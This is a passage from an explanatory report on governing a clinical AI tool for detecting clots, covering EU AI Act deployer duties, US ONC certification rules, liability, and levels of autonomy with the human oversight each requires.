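In the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. For medical devices, a simplified procedure limits reports under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights, so most clinical harm would be reported under the device rules. Until the authorities know of the incident, the AI system must not be altered in a way that could affect a later investigation. A hospital or maker that wants to return to an earlier version should therefore keep a working copy of the faulty one, with its inputs.

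### The hospital's duties in Europe and the United States

Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system is a deployer, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. A hospital using such a system must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and, where it controls the input data, ensure that they are relevant and representative. If the hospital has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities without undue delay.

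The hospital must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. This minimum is too short for the audit described above, which needs six or seven months of acceptances to detect a halving of the correction rate, then three months of follow-up for the last patients. Article 26 requires monitoring but does not specify what to measure or how often.

These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a tool already on the market by then will come under the act only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital that buys the clot tool in 2027 may therefore have no duties under Article 26 for some years. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, the Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where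 the device rules already give equal protection, so that parts of the act need not apply.

In the United States, the most closely related federal rules apply to companies that supply electronic health records. The HTI-1 rule, issued by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), made disclosures about predictive decision support a condition of certification. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) quotes the rule's definition of such support, which covers models that learn from training data and produce a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". Developers had to manage the risks of these tools and give users access to "source attributes", meaning information about a tool's quality and technical performance. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians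 to ask for this information.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, removes these requirements, including both the source attributes and the risk management duties, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC's reasons included developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. If they are right, these reports also bear on the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a physician can review, since that exemption relies on similar information.

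Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that the change leaves them to vet AI tools themselves, and that ONC may return to the subject in a later rule. FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law still apply. Beyond these protections, a hospital now depends largely on its contract with the supplier. A contract for the clot tool should give the hospital a description of the training data, the test results by subgroup, notice of each new version, access to the full log and the right to go back to an earlier version.

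### Who is liable

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how to allocate accountability when AI-supported action contributes to patient harm, so it may be unclear who is responsible when a physician accepts a wrong suggestion and the patient is harmed. In a lawsuit, the log could help either side. If the physician entered her own category before seeing the suggestion, the log can show that she formed her own view. It can also show that she abandoned a right answer, or that she confirmed a suggestion three seconds after it appeared.

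Fear of a lawsuit could also make physicians less willing to overrule a flag. If the physicians in the illustration accepted every positive suggestion as a precaution, they would confirm all 90 false alarms instead of 54.

### From suggesting a category to preparing orders

Developers are beginning to build tools that suggest a category and also prepare the next step. Liu and Liu propose five levels of autonomy, which would apply to the clot tool roughly as follows.

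| Level | Illustration: what the tool does for the man of 62 |
|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Displays his readings and relevant guidelines |
| A1, advisory decision support | Suggests that he has a clot |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares orders for a scan and a blood thinner, and releases them when the physician confirms |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Orders the scan itself, within set limits |
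| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages his treatment and adjusts it as his condition changes |

The level applies to a particular task and action, so one product could be at A3 for blood tests and A1 for drugs. At A2, Liu and Liu require the physician's authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. At A3, the tool acts without such authorisation at the time of the action.

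Moving from A1 to A2 makes it easier to agree with the tool than to disagree, although a physician still confirms every case. At A1 she has to write the orders either way, which gives her another occasion to think about the diagnosis. At A2 a single click accepts the category and releases the orders, while disagreeing means writing new ones. Busy physicians would probably accept more suggestions, and each wrong acceptance would do more harm. In the illustration, 54 patients per 1,000 without a clot would have an order for a blood thinner released, or 72 if the correction rate fell to 0.20.

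*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful before high-consequence or irreversible actions, not as a nominal final review. For the clot tool, this would mean that the physician's first confirmation orders only the scan, and she orders the blood thinner separately once she has the result. If the patient is too ill to wait for a scan, the physician should have to enter her own reason for treating him. It's harder to say how much review is enough. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with an AI system's autonomy.

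Liu and Liu propose that hospitals record what each tool may do and under which conditions, with local evidence, and reduce its authority when the conditions no longer hold. The correction rate is an obvious condition for A2, since the physician's confirmation is the only safeguard left before the orders take effect. For example, a department could return the tool to A1 if the rate fell below 0.30. But with a baseline of 0.40, it would have to audit about 4,900 accepted suggestions to detect a fall to 0.30 reliably. At 200 a month, that would take about two years.
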